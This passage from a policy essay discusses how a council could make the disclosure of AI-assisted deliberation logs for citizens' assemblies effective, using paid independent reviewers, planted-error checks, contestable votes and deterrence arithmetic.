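*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers a plausible reason. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the exact middle of the ranking. They seem to want to avoid a very low score but see little advantage in a very high one. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index's team also scored considerably higher. A high score therefore partly reflects how much work a company puts into reporting, which is close to what Power warned about.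 If a council gave contractors points for each document they published, they would probably publish more documents.

The scores also show that a company can release a model's weights without being open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released the weights of leading models, but Stanford HAI describes all three as quite opaque.

### What makes a review count

Assemblies provide little direct evidence about what makes disclosure effective. Evidence from licences, registers and government contracts suggests five conditions, some better supported than others.

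**Paying someone to read the log** has the best support. Few people volunteer to read long texts, and the Dutch register is gaining readers among people who use it for work. Even the AISPA audit, which covered only system prompts, needed a team of annotators and experts. The contractor should not choose the reviewer, for the reason Hickok gives about vendors that evaluate themselves. The council should pay the reviewer but not make the choice alone.

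**The reviewer finishes before the vote.** A small assembly's log takes a few hours to read, but checking it takes longer. A week between the final statement and the vote should be enough for the reviewer to repeat the process, ask questions and write 300 words for members. Having the text before the decision isn't enough, since almost no software shoppers read the licence even when they could do so before paying. Neumann and colleagues found that the most popular times to receive information about a prompt were at first use (60%) and when the system changed (55%). For the school site, that would mean a summary at the first session and a notice whenever the contractor edits the prompt.

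**The contractor has to answer.** AlgorithmWatch and Bits of Freedom both had a legal right to ask, but the replies they got were often late or evasive. The Energy Department's clause seems more promising because it gives the contractor a deadline and puts money at stake, although it is too new to judge its effects. The council could withhold a fifth of the fee until the reviewer confirms in writing that the contractor has answered every question. "We don't know why we ran it 22 times" should count as an answer, but members should see it before they vote.

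People have more reason to read disclosures when someone can reopen the result. In Amsterdam, the right to contest a decision was far more popular than the city's algorithm register. Some respondents thought that nothing could change once the city had adopted an algorithm, which would leave them little reason to read about it. The Energy Department's clause includes redoing the work, and an assembly could similarly ask for a new statement and a second ballot.

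Losing sides would be tempted to use this power after every vote, so the council needs to fix a test in advance. It could reopen the vote only if the fault might have moved enough votes to change the result. For the school site, a fault that might have affected three hall voters would be enough. The opening sentence swayed far more than three, so the council could reopen the vote if that opening had been chosen from 22 secret runs. It could not reopen the vote over a wrong date in the log.

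**The reviewer has to find planted errors.** PC Pitstop's offer in effect tested whether anyone was reading. Airports similarly check that screeners are paying attention by using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. For the assembly, an independent person could put ten errors into the reviewer's copy of the log, such as a missing critique, a changed model version or an edit from "many" to "some", while the public copy stayed correct.

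The results also give a rough estimate of what the reviewer missed. If the reviewer finds eight of the ten planted errors and four real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

4 × 10/8 = 5

so there may be one more. With only ten planted errors, this is imprecise. Finding eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, which puts the number of real errors between four and nine. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. An invented error may be more obvious than a subtle instruction about common ground, in which case the estimate is too low.

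The independent person should give a sealed list of the planted errors to a third party beforehand. Otherwise a contractor caught deleting a critique could claim the deletion was part of the test.

### Whether unread records still deter

Defenders of disclosure can reply that publishing the records works even if hardly anyone reads them, because a contractor that knows someone might look will behave better. Drivers likewise slow down for a speed camera that may be empty.

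Economists make a related argument about contracts. The "informed minority" hypothesis, as Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) call it in an earlier version of their study, is that in a competitive market, a few buyers who read the terms are enough to discipline the seller, which doesn't want to lose them. One or two readers in 1,000 seem too few to make much difference to sales.

A deliberation log doesn't need as many readers, because one person who finds a fault can prove it to everyone else. Willison found the line missing from Grok's published history without thousands of others having to look. Even at the rates for software licences, there is a 6% to 11% chance that at least one of 60 members would open the log. If each member had a 5% chance of opening it, the chance of at least one reader would be 95%. A member who opened the log could still miss the fault, but 22 runs would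 be hard to overlook.

People also change how they behave when they expect others to read the record. The Federal Reserve's committee members did, although partly by voicing less dissent.

Whether a contractor is deterred depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of discovery. For a contractor that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from cheating

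If a contractor could earn an extra £5,000 by slanting a statement to please the council, but discovery would cost it £200,000 in future work, a 2.5% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. Publishing the log could therefore deter slanting even if very few people read it.

But the council is the contractor's customer and controls most of the £200,000. If its officers wanted the hall and would hire the same contractor again, discovery might cost the contractor only £2,000 in awkward meetings, and it would still gain overall even if someone were certain to read the log. The threat works only if someone who doesn't share the council's preference can stop the payment or reopen the vote.
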